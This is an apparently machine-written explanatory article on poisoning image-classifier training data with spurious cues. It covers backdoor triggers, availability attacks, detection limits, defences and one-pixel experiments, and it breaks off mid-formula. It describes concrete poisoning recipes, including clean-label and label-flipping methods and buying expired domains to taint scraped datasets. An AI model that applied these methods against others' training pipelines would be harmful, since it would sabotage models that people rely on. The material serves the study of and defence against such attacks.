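# Dataset poisoning with spurious features: how a hidden pixel or a co-occurring object can replace the intended label signal

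## What a poisoned training set is

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. In image recognition, one form pairs a visual cue with a label, such as a recoloured pixel in every picture of a dog, a pattern too faint to see, or a tennis ball in every dog photograph. A model trained on these pictures can learn to recognise the cue instead of the dog. It then does well on pictures with the cue and badly on pictures without it.

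The idea of poisoning training data began in computer security. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2017 Gu and colleagues published BadNets, in which they trained image classifiers to react to a small patch in the picture.

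### How an image classifier learns

A computer stores a colour picture as an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in this format, divided into ten classes, including dogs and ships. In supervised learning, every training picture has a label. The model, usually a neural network, is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns the pixel values into one score per class.

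Training adjusts the parameters so as to make a quantity called the loss small. Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, used the standard choice, cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log\left(\frac{e^{x_y}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the score for class $j$, and $y$ is the class on the label. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. A network that gives a dog picture a 90% chance of being a dog has a loss of about 0.11 on it; at 10% the loss is about 2.3. Any function of the pixels that produces the right labels lowers the loss, whether or not it uses features such as fur or ears.

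Developers normally split their pictures at random into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for tracking progress and choosing settings, and a test set for the final evaluation. A random split makes the three sets resemble one another, so a cue that ran throughout the collection before the split will appear in all of them.

### Signals, cues and shortcuts

The intended signal is the part of a picture that should decide its label. For a classifier that has to tell dogs from ships, that is the dog or the ship itself. A cue is any other part of the picture that predicts the label in the training set. Water is a natural cue for ships. If someone paints the same corner pixel red in every dog picture, that pixel is a planted cue for dogs.

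A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The red pixel is clearly spurious, because images of dogs outside the dataset do not contain it. Water is partly spurious, because it predicts the wrong label for a ship in dry dock or a dog in a lake. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious feature, such as "red pixel means dog, no red pixel means ship".

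A model can learn shortcuts even when no one has tampered with its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

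What counts as spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background predicts the kind of bird. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds, but the bird is spurious if the task is to classify habitats. The pictures and labels could be the same for both tasks, so the data alone cannot determine which rule is intended.

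Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as the correlation between ships and water. Others come from how someone collected the pictures, as when every waterbird photograph happens to have a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. Most correlations of the second kind are accidental, but data poisoning creates them deliberately.

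*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter definition. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and requires that during training the spurious part add information about the label beyond what the core part holds, and that afterwards it add none. This works well for noisy or mislabelled data, but less well when every label is right, because the dog then already determines the label. The red pixel adds no information and so would not count as spurious, although a network may still rely on it. Steinmann and colleagues require only a correlation between the label and any part of the input that is irrelevant to the task. This looser condition covers both situations and is more useful for poisoning.

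### What an attacker can change

An attacker who works through the dataset has up to three powers: over pixel values, over the choice of images, and over labels.

An attacker who can change pixel values turns an original picture $x$ into $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Attackers who want to stay unnoticed limit its size. An attacker who chooses the images doesn't need to edit them. For example, they could assemble the dog half of a dataset from photographs that all include a tennis ball. Each picture would be genuine and correctly labeled, so someone inspecting them one at a time would find nothing wrong. An attacker who controls the labels can label a picture of a ship "dog".

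NIST groups the first two powers under training data control and treats access to the labels separately, because many attackers lack it. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can submit a file to a shared database, but antivirus software assigns the label. NIST also lists control over the model's parameters and the training code, but an attacker who only poisons data needs neither.

In clean-label poisoning, every image keeps its correct label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls poisoning that changes labels "dirty-label", while other sources call it "poisoned-label". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) lists several older names for clean-label attacks, including "plausible" and "defensible" attacks.

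*NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defences, describes how each type of attacker makes a planted mark produce a chosen label. A label-changing attacker picks training pictures at random, adds the mark and changes their labels to the chosen one. A clean-label attacker adds the mark to pictures that already belong to the chosen class and leaves the labels unchanged. To make the red pixel produce the label "dog", the first attacker would add it to some ships and label them "dog", while the second would add it to dogs.

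The two recipes differ in how useful the pixel is to the network. On a ship labelled "dog", everything in the picture except the pixel contradicts the label, so the network can match the label only by using the pixel or by memorising that one picture. On a marked dog, the animal also predicts the label, so the network could ignore the pixel and still be right. This fits what *NT-ML* reports, that clean-label attacks are harder to notice and succeed less often. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, though, that many clean-label attacks allow perturbations large enough to leave the pictures visibly corrupted.

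The poison rate is the number of altered pictures divided by the number of pictures in the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each of its 10 classes, so marking every dog picture gives a poison rate of 10%.

### Replacing the signal or adding to it

Suppose the network has picked up the red pixel. Two quite different models can result, and the word "poisoned" gets used for both.

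In one, the cue has *replaced* the intended signal. The network looks for the pixel and has learned little or nothing about dogs, so it fails on ordinary photographs. Poisoning with this aim is an availability attack; *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) compares it to a denial of service. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, write the aim as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

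$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{j \in \text{test}} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_j),\, y_j\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i \in \text{train}} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner part is ordinary training, in which the developer finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that give the lowest loss on the perturbed pictures. In the outer part, the attacker chooses the perturbations so that the trained network has the highest possible loss on clean test pictures. Training therefore appears to succeed, because the loss on the perturbed pictures is low, but the resulting model is useless on clean ones.

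In the other model, the network learns the cue in addition to the intended signal. It can still distinguish dogs from ships, but it also classifies any picture with the red pixel as a dog. This is a backdoor, and the pixel is its trigger. The attacker gains nothing until the finished model receives a picture with the trigger. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

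We can tell these models apart with two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Trigger accuracy, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of test pictures containing the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label. If that label is "dog", it makes sense to leave pictures of dogs out of the second measurement, since the model could label them "dog" without responding to the trigger.

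| State of the model | Clean accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | High | Low |
| Cue has replaced the signal | Low | High |
| Cue added as a backdoor | High | High |

Trigger accuracy alone cannot distinguish the last two rows. A network that uses only the pixel will classify a marked ship as a dog just as reliably as a network with a backdoor, so a paper that reports only trigger accuracy has not shown that the pixel has replaced the intended signal.

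Clean accuracy can also mislead if the test pictures come from the attacker. Alberti and colleagues altered one pixel in both the training and the validation pictures of a class, and the accuracy curves looked the same as those for untouched data. NIST says that standard performance figures usually expose availability attacks, but they can do so only when computed on pictures the attacker never handled.

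Average accuracy can also hide the failure. If the attacker marks only the dogs in a ten-class dataset, and the model then misses every unmarked dog but handles the other classes as before, clean accuracy drops by at most ten percentage points. A developer might blame a weak model, but measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal the problem. Alberti and colleagues call the altered pixel in their experiment a backdoor, but they also wanted the network to fail on unmarked pictures of the tampered class. They remark that a real attacker would prefer to avoid this failure.

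A developer cannot detect a true backdoor by measuring clean accuracy, however carefully. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting attack success rate as well. Researchers who planted the trigger can easily measure this rate, but a developer who downloaded the data does not know what the trigger looks like and so cannot add it to the test pictures.

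The two outcomes may still have a common mechanism. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several poisoning methods and measured which neurons became active together. The patterns differed from those in cleanly trained networks for all six availability attacks they tried and for almost all the backdoors. They interpret both kinds of attack as creating shortcuts inside the network. Such shortcuts could still have very different effects on ordinary pictures.

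Surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also include targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify particular pictures, such as those of one person's face, and to behave normally otherwise. It doesn't create a cue that the attacker could add to other pictures to get them misclassified.

### Adversarial examples and label errors

An adversarial example is a test picture that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The model's training data can be clean. A backdoor attack also uses an altered test picture, but it exploits a weakness that the attacker created during training. Goldblum and colleagues note that one backdoor trigger works on any picture and on any model trained on the poisoned data, whereas attackers usually compute an adversarial perturbation for a specific picture and model.

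This second difference is a matter of degree. NIST notes that "universal" adversarial perturbations, each of which works on most pictures, carry over between network designs. Alberti and colleagues' claim that even a universal perturbation fools only the network for which someone computed it was therefore too strong. The safer test for poisoning is whether anyone altered the training set.

Random label errors supply no cue for the network to learn. If an annotator labels a few hundred dogs as ships, those pictures share no feature that sets them apart from other dog pictures, so there is no rule to learn from them. Turner and colleagues observe that flexible models can memorise such outliers without getting worse on clean data, and NIST says that an attacker who only flips labels may need to flip a large percentage of them to ruin a model. Label-changing poisoning does more damage per picture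 because its wrong labels coincide with a visible feature. Clean-label poisoning contains no label errors, so established methods for repairing noisy labels offer no protection against it, as Alberti and colleagues point out.

### Who would do it

The poisoner may be a saboteur. Alberti and colleagues imagine someone who publishes a large, useful and slightly manipulated dataset, and waits for companies and researchers to adopt it. Goldblum and colleagues describe outsiders who don't own the dataset but leave altered pictures on the web for automated collectors to pick up. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier work on a more direct route, involving LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two very large image collections that point to pictures on other people's websites. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of such a collection by buying expired website domains, which amounts to 40,000 pictures out of 400 million.

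A saboteur who wants victims to keep using the model has good reason to prefer a backdoor, because a model that fails on ordinary pictures will probably never be deployed. Backdoors can also be harmless. A company can plant one in its own model as a watermark, then prove it owns a stolen copy by showing that it knows the trigger.

The other possible poisoner is the owner of the pictures, who, by contrast, wants the trained model to fail. People who post photographs online may object to strangers scraping them to train, say, a face recognition system. They can perturb the photographs before posting so that a model trained on them does not generalise, which makes the collection an unlearnable dataset. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such protections, defines success as poor performance on clean test data, which makes these protections availability attacks.

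In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) define the owner's goal as making a model trained on the protected pictures score no higher than a small value $\tau$ on clean test pictures, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The owner wants both $\alpha$ and $\tau$ to be as low as possible *whatever* training method the scraper uses. This is demanding because the owner must fix the perturbation before the scraper chooses a method. Zhang and colleagues also reverse the usual labels, calling the person who perturbs the data the defender and the person who trains on it the adversary.

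## Why the training data cannot say which rule is meant

A label specifies the right answer for a training picture but not the reason it is right. Both saboteurs and people who protect their own photographs exploit this gap.

The argument that a poisoned training set leaves this reason open has four steps:

1. In the training set, the cue predicts the label as well as the object does.
2. Training lowers the loss, and the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels.
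3. So a rule that uses the cue and a rule that uses the object can reach the same loss, and nothing in the training set favours the object.
4. If the validation pictures come from the same poisoned collection, the two rules tie there as well, and validation does not reveal the error.

### Two rules for cats and dogs

Take a training set of 1,000 cat pictures and 1,000 dog pictures. Every cat picture has a small blue square in one corner, and no dog picture has one. The object rule is "if the animal is a cat, answer cat; otherwise dog". The cue rule is "if there is a blue square, answer cat; otherwise dog". On three sets of pictures, each half cats and half dogs, they score as follows:

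| Pictures | Object rule | Cue rule |
|---|---|---|
| Square on cats only, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| No squares at all | 100% | 50% (every picture gets "dog") |
| Square on dogs only | 100% | 0% |

Only the first row is visible to someone who has nothing but the poisoned collection.

A third rule, "answer cat if there is a cat or a blue square", scores 100% in the first two rows and 50% in the third, which makes it a backdoor. The same training set is therefore compatible with a sound model, a useless one and a backdoored one. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training algorithm finds.

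Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, use a notation that makes the tie exact. They treat a picture $x$ as a combination of two sets of features:

$$x = \Phi_X(x_{\text{inv}},\, x_{\text{sp}}), \qquad y = \Phi_Y(x_{\text{inv}})$$

The invariant features $x_{\text{inv}}$ determine the label $y$, and the spurious features $x_{\text{sp}}$ do not. The function $\Phi_X$ combines both into an image. In the image experiments, it adds a pattern to the pixel values and clips any value outside the permitted range. When $x_{\text{sp}} = 0$, the image has no spurious feature.

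In the cat and dog set, $x_{\text{sp}}$ is the blue square for every cat and 0 for every dog, so anyone who knows $x_{\text{sp}}$ also knows $y$. Now compare a function $f_{\text{obj}}$ that uses only $x_{\text{inv}}$ with a function $f_{\text{cue}}$ that uses only $x_{\text{sp}}$, and let both give the correct class the same score. For every training picture $i$,

$$L\big(f_{\text{obj}}(x_i),\, y_i\big) = L\big(f_{\text{cue}}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

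The two rules have the same loss on every picture, so their losses are equal whether the dataset has 2,000 pictures or two million. Collecting more data from the same source does not help distinguish the rules.

As with the waterbirds and their habitats, someone has already decided which features should determine the label, but the notation doesn't show this choice. The square matches the label as well as the cat does, so swapping the two sets of features would generate exactly the same training data.

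The fourth step, about validation, also applies well beyond poisoning. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that the usual training objective, by definition, does not determine how a model performs on differently distributed data, because developers estimate the error on data like the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, the same training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Those cases involved no attacker, but an attacker can choose a cue on which the rules disagree completely.

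### Three objections

Two rules with equal loss are not necessarily equally likely to be learned, because network designs and training methods have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some rules over others. That bias might favour the animal, but then the training method would have selected the object rule, not the data. The bias can also favour the blue square. Bell and Wang cite work suggesting that networks tend to learn simple rules, and a fixed blue square is simpler than a cat.

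A stronger objection is that cues are seldom perfect. Suppose only 950 of the 1,000 cats have the square. The cue rule now gets 50 training pictures wrong and the object rule gets none wrong, so the object rule fits the training set better. But the rule "answer cat if there is a square; otherwise look at the animal" also gets every picture right. An imperfect cue therefore rules out complete dependence on the cue, but not partial dependence.

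The object is rarely a perfect predictor either. Suppose annotators mislabelled 40 of the 2,000 pictures, and the attacker then added the square to every picture labelled "cat", including the mislabelled ones. The object rule would be 98% accurate in training and the cue rule 100%. The first premise is then false, which helps the attacker, because the cue predicts the recorded labels better than the animal does.

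A last objection concerns the definition of "spurious". Suppose a photo agency stamps its logo on all its cat pictures and none of its dog pictures, and always will. Suppose also that the classifier will only ever process this agency's pictures. The logo rule will then always give the right label. If a spurious feature is one that stops predicting the label when people use the model, the logo is not spurious, and the developer has no reason to complain.

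But if the agency starts to stamp every picture, including those of dogs, the logo rule will call every future image a cat. A cue stays reliable only if it keeps both appearing and its relation to the label, and the training set holds no information about whether that relation will last.

### What makes a feature spurious

Researchers disagree on what would settle the logo case. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and sorted the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious, allowing more than one reason per paper.

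| Why the correlation counts as spurious | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

The permanent cat logo passes the first test but fails the second. It probably also fails the human test, since a person asked to sort cats from dogs would look at the animals. The X-ray network that relied on a hospital's metal token fails on almost any reading, but the reason depends on the reading. One can fault it for using something irrelevant to lungs, for failing at new hospitals, for not reasoning as a doctor would, or for putting patients at risk.

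The standard test in statistics is causal, and it gives odd results here. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the moonlight, so the size of the tide predicts how bright the night will be, although changing the tide would not change the light. A statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and useful for prediction. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer intends and is rarely a property of the data.

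For poisoning, the test on new data is the most practical, because clean accuracy measures it. One weakness, which Bell and Wang also identify, is that researchers seldom specify *which* new data they mean. No correlation holds across every conceivable dataset, so if "new data" means any dataset at all, every correlation is spurious. A developer who wants to call the blue square spurious has to specify which pictures the model will run on.

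Even a cue that passes this test can be dangerous, because someone may add it on purpose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, describes a classifier that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the classifier learns to associate soccer fields with schools. The association is real and will persist, but a military that knows about it could build a soccer field on its base and have the base classified as a school.

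*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses a similar criterion. People use context too, so relying on a correlated background is not always harmful. It becomes harmful when the background alone is enough to produce the class, even with no object of that class in the picture. By this standard, relying on the agency's logo is a fault in the classifier from the start, since anyone could paste the logo onto a picture of a dog.

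### Can anyone tell a trigger from a natural feature?

A training set that doesn't distinguish the cue from the object also poses a problem for a defender who inspects it for planted cues. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

The researchers support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures without changing the labels, so each poisoned picture was a correctly labelled cat in a hat, which is unusual but plausible. Models trained on these pictures shifted towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a test picture. In the second, they left the training set unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a test picture was enough to make an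 ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which antlers pushed CIFAR-10 models towards "deer".

Such natural backdoors also exist outside image recognition. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found them in models that analyse computer programs, where certain tokens triggered wrong predictions although nobody had planted those tokens. It attributes these backdoors to shortcuts learned from clean but biased data. A planted hat and a natural tennis ball get into a dataset in different ways, but the dataset does not record how.

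Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a similar formal result. They consider a detector that must work for any distribution of clean data and any sufficiently different distribution of poisoned data. If the number of possible data points is infinite, every such detector does no better than chance in at least one case, even if it sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. If the number is finite, the minimum training set size needed for detection grows roughly with its square root. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the required number of training pictures would have about 3,700 digits, while the actual training set has 50,000 pictures.

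As Pichler and colleagues say, this worst-case result rules out a universal detector, but not one built for particular attacks. Their proof also shows that a detector that knows the clean distribution can always succeed if poisoned examples never look like anything in it. A pure red corner pixel might nearly meet that condition, but a cat in a hat does not, since one could appear in clean data.

Every defence therefore needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues find one in each family of earlier defences:

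- Some defences assume that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster in the network's internal activations. Attackers who know this can design poison that blends in.
- Some assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which the hat does not.
- Some assume that poisoned pictures do not help accuracy on clean ones, but correctly labelled poison can help.
- Some assume that features found in many pictures are enough for good accuracy, whereas real datasets also depend on rare ones.

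Their own assumption is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. They define strength by counting. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on pictures with feature $\phi$ when its training set contained exactly $k$ other pictures with that feature, where the output is the margin in favour of the labelled class. The strength is the effect of one more such picture:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

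They assume that if the trigger appears in $p$ training pictures, its strength at some fixed fraction of $p$ is greater, by a clear margin, than that of any other feature that also appears in $p$ pictures. They reason that a successful backdoor must take the model from failing on triggered pictures to succeeding on them, so the output has to climb steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$. And if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

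To test this, they poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and trained 100,000 small networks for each, usually on random halves of the data. They checked how well estimated strength separated poisoned pictures from clean ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is chance. Seven settings scored between 97 and 99.9. The eighth, with 5% of the pictures marked and relabelled, scored 60.9. Half of the poisoned pictures were already enough for the networks to learn that backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 99.3.

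The failure shows a gap in the reasoning, because a steep climb somewhere does not guarantee a steep climb where the defender measures. Khaddaj and colleagues also found the problem by examining pictures they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender could not do. Still, their defence worked well once corrected. They removed the 10% of pictures with the most suspicious scores (20% in the difficult setting) and retrained. Accuracy on test pictures with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two to three percentage points.

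The assumption does not help with the cat and dog set, because "has a blue square" and "is a cat" apply to the same 1,000 training pictures. Strength depends only on which pictures have the feature, so the two features are equally strong. A defender who flagged the strongest feature anyway would flag every cat, and removing the flagged pictures would remove the class. The method is better suited to a backdoor planted in a small part of the data than to a cue that covers a whole class.

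Reese and colleagues provide separate evidence that planted triggers tend to be stronger than natural ones. They took clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers and searched for small patches that would make each model misread a sign. In some poisoned models, they found the planted trigger this way. Otherwise, no patch of the same form as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always. Although they warn in their summary that natural weaknesses make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one, they conclude that planted triggers are in effect a different class of attack. That fits the strongest-feature assumption, but the programme had deliberately built its triggers to be reliable. If an attacker accepted a success rate of 70%, the trigger would be harder to distinguish from a natural weakness.

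### Triggers as spurious features

If triggers resemble natural features so closely, then perhaps the research on spurious correlations already covers them. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, say that a trigger is "precisely a spurious feature". They write $Z$ for the trigger, $y_t$ for the attacker's chosen label and $e_p$ for the poisoned dataset:

$$P(Y = y_t \mid Z \neq 0,\, E = e_p) = 1$$

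In the poisoned data, every picture with a trigger has the label the attacker chose. In the real world, adding the trigger to a picture does not change what the picture shows. The trigger's relation to the label therefore differs between the two settings, which makes it a spurious feature by one definition.

But the definition also requires a content feature, such as the animal, that has the same relation to the label in every setting and is nearly enough on its own to predict it. Clean-label poisoning meets this condition, because a marked dog is still a dog labelled "dog". Label-changing poisoning does not, because it changes the content feature's relation to the label as well as the trigger's. If an attacker marks 100 of 5,000 ships and labels them "dog", then 2% of the ships in the training set are labelled "dog", compared with none outside it.

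This also changes the argument about underdetermination. The object contradicts the label on the relabelled ships, so the rules do not fit the data equally well here. The better fit is a rule that uses the trigger on marked pictures and the object on the rest, which is a backdoor. Methods that look for the feature with the most stable relation to the label may still help, but they are not guaranteed to find one that is perfectly stable.

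He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned the same idea into a working defence for text classifiers. For each word $a$ and label $y$, they computed

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y \mid a)}{\sqrt{p(y \mid a)\,\big(1 - p(y \mid a)\big)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of texts containing the word with label $y$, $p(y \mid a)$ is the share expected if the word were neutral, and $n$ is the number of texts containing the word. If half the film reviews in a collection are labelled negative, and a word appears in 400 reviews that are all labelled negative, the word gets a $z$ of 20. He and colleagues deleted every text that contained a word with an extreme score. They also tried the same calculation on grammatical structures.

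With 20% of the training texts poisoned and relabelled, the word filter found every text whose trigger was a set of rare words on all four datasets and discarded at most 3.6% of the clean texts. It did less well when the trigger was a sentence structure. On a collection of news articles, the combined word and grammar filter missed 7.2% of the poisoned texts and discarded 32% of the clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

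This defence is harder to apply to pictures for two reasons. First, it needs a list of candidate features to count. In text, a program can go through every word. The same count would work for a pixel at a fixed position, but a hat looks different in every photograph, and no list of possible objects is complete. Second, the defence assumes that an innocent word should be roughly neutral between the labels, but the features of a picture that ought to decide its label strongly favour one label. On the cat and dog set, a cat's ears would get as extreme a score as the blue square.

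## A single altered pixel

Two experiments showed that altering one pixel per picture, without changing any labels, can be enough to poison a training set. In 2018 Alberti and colleagues altered one pixel in every training picture of a single class, so that the pixel would later work as a trigger. In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues gave each class its own altered pixel to make any network trained on the pictures useless.

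Researchers usually use "one-pixel attack" to mean an attack on a network that has already been trained. In *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched each test picture for a pixel whose change would make the network misclassify that picture. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) still defines the attack as a change to the input of an existing classifier. Alberti and colleagues cite the 2017 result as their reason for trying a single pixel, but they made the same alteration to thousands of training pictures so that the network would learn to associate it with a class.

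### One blue value in one class

Alberti and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of about 100,000 house-number digits from Google Street View. Both contain 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The researchers chose one pixel location at random and set its blue value to 0 in every training and validation picture of one class, which they call class A. They left the red and green values alone, so they changed only one of the 3,072 numbers in each of these pictures, or about 0.03%.

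How visible the change is depends on the picture. A white pixel turns yellow when it loses its blue, but a nearly black pixel hardly changes. In one of the paper's two example photographs of airplanes, the altered pixel is fairly easy to see, but in the other it is hard to find even for someone who knows where to look.

For the final test, the researchers moved the alteration to another class, B. On CIFAR-10, class A was airplanes and class B was automobiles:

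| Class | Training and validation pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes (A) | Blue value set to 0 | Unaltered |
| Automobiles (B) | Unaltered | Blue value set to 0 |
| The other eight | Unaltered | Unaltered |

They set three conditions for success:

1. During training and validation, the network recognises class A about as well as a network trained on the original data. They call this non-obtrusiveness.
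2. It often classifies test pictures of class B as class A when they have the altered pixel. This is trigger strength.
3. It often misclassifies test pictures of class A that lack the altered pixel. They call this causality effectiveness, because it checks that the pixel was responsible for the network's answers.

One simple rule would meet all three conditions: "if the pixel is altered, answer airplane; otherwise choose among the other nine classes based on the object". It fits the training data because that data contains no unaltered airplanes. On the test set, the network would then give an unaltered airplane one of the other nine labels and label an altered automobile as an airplane.

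The pixel's blue value was an imperfect cue. A dark pixel in an unaltered picture of a truck can also have a blue value of 0, and in some airplane pictures the value must have been close to 0 before the alteration. A network that checked only this value would therefore make some mistakes in training. It could do better by comparing the pixel with its neighbours, or by also using some of the airplane's real features.

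The researchers trained six networks for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. Four were the well-known designs AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They designed the other two themselves, a small network with three convolutional layers (BCNN) and a version of ResNet-18 adapted to small images (SIRRN). Their plot of SIRRN's training and validation accuracy shows no significant difference between tampered and original data, so the first condition held.

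For the second condition, they measured how often each network misclassified class B:

| Network | CIFAR-10, original training data | CIFAR-10, tampered | SVHN, original training data | SVHN, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCNN | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| SIRRN | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
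| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

Every network got worse on both datasets. VGG-16 normally misclassified about one automobile in 19, but after tampering it misclassified nine in ten. DenseNet-121 misclassified fewer automobiles after tampering, but its error rate on them still rose by a factor of 23.

These percentages count every wrong answer, including automobiles that the network classified as trucks. Trigger accuracy counts only automobiles classified as airplanes, so it may be lower than the figures for tampered data but cannot be higher. The researchers present the third condition and the labels given in error through confusion matrices, grids showing how often a network gave each label to the pictures of each class. They conclude that tampering can both make a network mistake one class for another and prevent it from recognising the tampered class without its pixel.

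ResNet-18 was the exception, misclassifying fewer than half of the altered pictures on either dataset. Alberti and colleagues attribute this to the small size of their pictures, since the network was designed for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and they suspect that the same mismatch explains its poor performance on the original CIFAR-10. But a general weakness on small pictures cannot be the whole reason, because ResNet-18 did as well as the other networks on the original SVHN data, with 3.6% errors, and was still less affected by the tampering. Picture size may still matter in another way, since enlarging a picture can blend the altered pixel with its neighbours. However, VGG-16 was also designed for large pictures, and it was among the networks that the tampering affected most.

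In the magazine article *A single pixel to fool an algorithm*, Schlegel reports a stronger effect than the paper does. He describes the experiment with dogs as the tampered class and ships as the other, and writes that five of the six networks classified more than 70% of the ships as dogs and recognised fewer than 1% of the unaltered dogs. In the paper, only four networks exceeded 70% on each dataset, even counting all wrong answers. The paper's figures are preferable because it describes the method and includes a table for each network.

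The paper appeared at a workshop of the 2018 European Conference on Computer Vision, and its authors call the experiments preliminary. They report one result per network and dataset, based on a randomly chosen location and one pair of classes. The networks might rank differently with another location.

### A pixel for every class

Wu and colleagues wanted to help people protect their pictures from unauthorised use in training. Earlier protections added faint noise to the whole picture, and the owner first had to train a neural network to produce that noise. Wu and colleagues looked for a cue that the owner could calculate from the pictures alone.

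Their method changes one pixel to the same colour at the same position in every picture of a class, and each class gets its own combination of colour and position. On CIFAR-10, this requires ten combinations and changes all 50,000 training pictures. Unlike Alberti and colleagues, they replace all three colour values of the pixel and don't choose its position at random.

To choose a pixel for class $k$, they calculate a score for each candidate position $p$ and colour $\xi$:

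$$G_k(p, \xi) = \frac{\text{mean of } d(x)}{\text{variance of } d(x)}, \qquad d(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big|x_j(p) - \xi_j\big|$$

The mean and variance are taken over all training pictures $x$ of the class. The number $x_j(p)$ is the strength of red, green or blue at position $p$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\xi_j$ is the corresponding value of the new colour. So $d(x)$ measures how much the pixel changes in one picture. It is 0 if the pixel already had the new colour and 3 if a black pixel turns white.

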